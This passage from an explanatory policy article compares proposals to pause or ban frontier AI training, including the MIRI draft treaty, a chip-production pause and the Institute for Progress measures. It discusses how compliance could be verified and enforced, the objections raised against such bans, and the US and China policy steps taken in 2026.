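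A domestic ban does not stop foreign developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but fairly pessimistic about both.

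When rivals agree on a ban, each wants proof that the other is complying. Both have some reason to cooperate with inspectors, because refusing access would give the other an excuse to resume training. The Institute for Progress warns that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Better monitoring tools would let governments restrict only particular activities.

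Imposing a ban on an unwilling state is far harder, as Iran's nuclear programme shows. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Since then, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have been able to visit only the power station at Bushehr, according to The Insider's *AP*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report from November 2026. They could not check 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which IAEA rules require them to verify every month. That is about ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one nuclear bomb. The agency's director-general said he could not confirm that the programme was peaceful, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently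 and Iran's conditions were met.

The strikes damaged the facilities, but they also meant that the inspectors no longer knew where the material was. An attack on a data centre would similarly destroy chips, but copies of the weights might survive elsewhere, and the government would have little reason to let inspectors look for them. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that pursued superintelligence, and would let states escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. Such pressure might succeed against a small country that imports its chips. Fithian told Nautilus that other countries could slow down a superpower that openly kept building, but that reaching an agreement with it would be much easier than forcing it to stop.

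### Three complete proposals

| | MIRI draft | "Hardwired" pause | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bans training above 10²⁴ operations and research toward superintelligence | Stops production of chips that can train frontier models | Bans nothing yet; prepares rules and tools |
| Parties | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | United States and China, preferably with others | United States, with talks with China and other countries |
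| Institutions | Executive council and technical body | Controls on chip factories and suppliers; international research sites | Larger CAISI and a public-private verification consortium |
| Timetable | In stages, then possibly decades | About ten years | Preparation now; action only if AI research passes a risk threshold |

Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions in the MIRI draft until researchers had, for example, spent years successfully solving problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The draft is the most demanding of the three plans because its low limit requires an almost complete count of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that members meet at least once a year to review the limit. The MIRI draft has a faster way to change its limit. At the rate of progress MIRI assumes, a limit could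 become three times too high between annual meetings.

The October 2026 hardwired pause proposal mainly aims to prevent models well beyond Astra, so it can tolerate more missing chips than MIRI's can, at least in the early years. Switching to inference-only chips would also make a later violation harder. But three of the proposal's authors concede in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a complete enough count of existing chips. They also say the length of the pause would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

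The Institute for Progress isn't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and its 23 proposed measures are meant to be worthwhile even if the danger is small. They include better intelligence on foreign AI projects, a data centre built to be fully verifiable, and competitions in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team that cheats. Each team would run real AI workloads on a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for about 500 H100s. These competitions could measure how often determined cheats are caught, which is missing from all existing estimates of feasibility. However, a state could hide a violation with far more skill and money than a competition team.

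Some of the measures may conflict. The institute recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, but it also wants the United States to develop guidelines and prepare verification jointly with China. The controls could give American negotiators more leverage, but they could equally lead Chinese officials to see verification as another way to hold their country back.

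A government should also ask what happens when a ban ends. If companies have kept building data centres, they can use the extra computing power to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this effect by adding up the hazard over time; when the total is small, it is close to a probability. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 while the developer waits with its existing model, but lowers the later hazard by 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the total, because the developer's existing model is by then more dangerous. The result assumes that the danger of each advance grows in proportion to its speed. If danger rises faster, a rush to catch up could make even an early pause harmful. The hardwired plan would limit the rush by removing chips that can train, whereas the MIRI draft leaves existing chips in place.

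### The case for optimism

Supporters of a ban point out how few companies make the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping a single machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Mint article. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published with a book that argues for a ban, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain.

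Controlling new chips is realistic because a few governments could stop production by acting on a handful of companies. This would do much less to control the millions of chips already sold. Those governments would also have to take account of China, which has its own chip industry. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of chip-printing machine but still needs foreign components.

He also points out that buying expensive equipment leaves records. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers will normally report them to the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a valuable deduction. Tax records could help a regulator find ordinary companies' chips, but they would be less useful against a smuggler with false papers or a secret project run by a government that controls its own tax office.

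The best argument that monitoring is feasible is that leading training runs are so large. The worked example supports this argument if the limit is set near Astra's size, but not if it is set hundreds of times lower.

### The sceptics' objections

Critics fear that a government could use the monitoring system against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since their plan centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, and note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear publications. Those precedents show that a democracy can have such powers, but not that it will always use them well. How intrusive the monitoring is also depends on what the law bans. Counting chips in data centres mostly affects companies, while enforcing a ban on research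 requires officials to question people about their work and ideas.

A ban could also concentrate economic power. The Mint piece warns that the developers of today's leading models could become privileged monopolists, because nobody could lawfully train a better model. Gil Luria, a technology analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation to prevent competition. The usual reply is that governments can regulate the incumbents' prices and market power. Scher and colleagues add that without a ban, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a serious concern for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade a small company that sees only that it is shut out of the market.

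Companies and governments also have secrets to protect. The Institute for Progress suggests that a trusted AI system could examine confidential files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. This would reveal less than a human inspector might remember. But both sides would have to trust the AI's judgement, and neither could check a disputed answer without showing somebody the files.

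Open weights limit what any ban can achieve, but a ban on training can still stop developers from publishing more powerful models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to focus on how people run them, and restrictions on training matter less. This gives supporters of a ban a good reason to act early, but it also means asking for sacrifices before the danger is obvious to everyone.

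The hardest objection to answer is that AI development needs less and less compute. Scher and colleagues propose banning research on better methods, which raises the problem of surveillance again. The alternative is to accept that a compute limit only delays AI development and to decide in advance how governments will use the extra time.

Mutual distrust makes all these problems worse. In June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before calling for a slowdown. After American executives repeated the call in September, China's foreign ministry described it as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute this response partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment, and think its position may change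 if Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models.

Holliday and Fithian reply that the two countries need not trust each other if each can verify what the other does. The Mint article adds that they would be playing a repeated game, in which a cheat may lose more from the collapse of the agreement than it gains. The detection rate needed to deter a purely self-interested state is:

required probability of detection = gain from success ÷ (gain from success + loss if caught)

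If a government gains 10 units by cheating successfully and loses 20 if caught, inspectors need to catch more than a third of violations to deter it. If it believes that superintelligence would give it lasting dominance worth 1,000 units, inspectors need to catch about 98 per cent. But a government that expects superintelligence to destroy it as well has no reason to cheat. What leaders believe about the technology may therefore matter as much as the quality of the inspections.

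The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article mainly credits American promises to defend allies for the restraint other states have shown. Four more nuclear states in over half a century is a fairly good record for a treaty meant to limit the spread of weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. It is a less reassuring precedent for MIRI, which believes that one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

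### What governments have accepted

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could give the government some experience of checking AI companies from inside, but the accord sets no limit on the size of training runs.

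Congress has considered binding rules that also stop short of a ban. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Regulators could use the reports to learn about systems that no customer has seen. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed outlawing the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States. Inspectors could enforce that with satellite images and building permits, but the measure would block new capacity for lawful services and would not stop developers from training models on existing chips.

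After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

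Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. At the same summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That same month, Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but that is not the administration's policy.

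*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November with American and Chinese contributors, goes further than the two governments have by examining how they could cooperate on verification. The official dialogue could become the first stage of something like the MIRI draft, which also begins with transparency and confidence-building. But neither the accord nor the dialogue yet gives one country's inspectors the right to enter the other's data centres.
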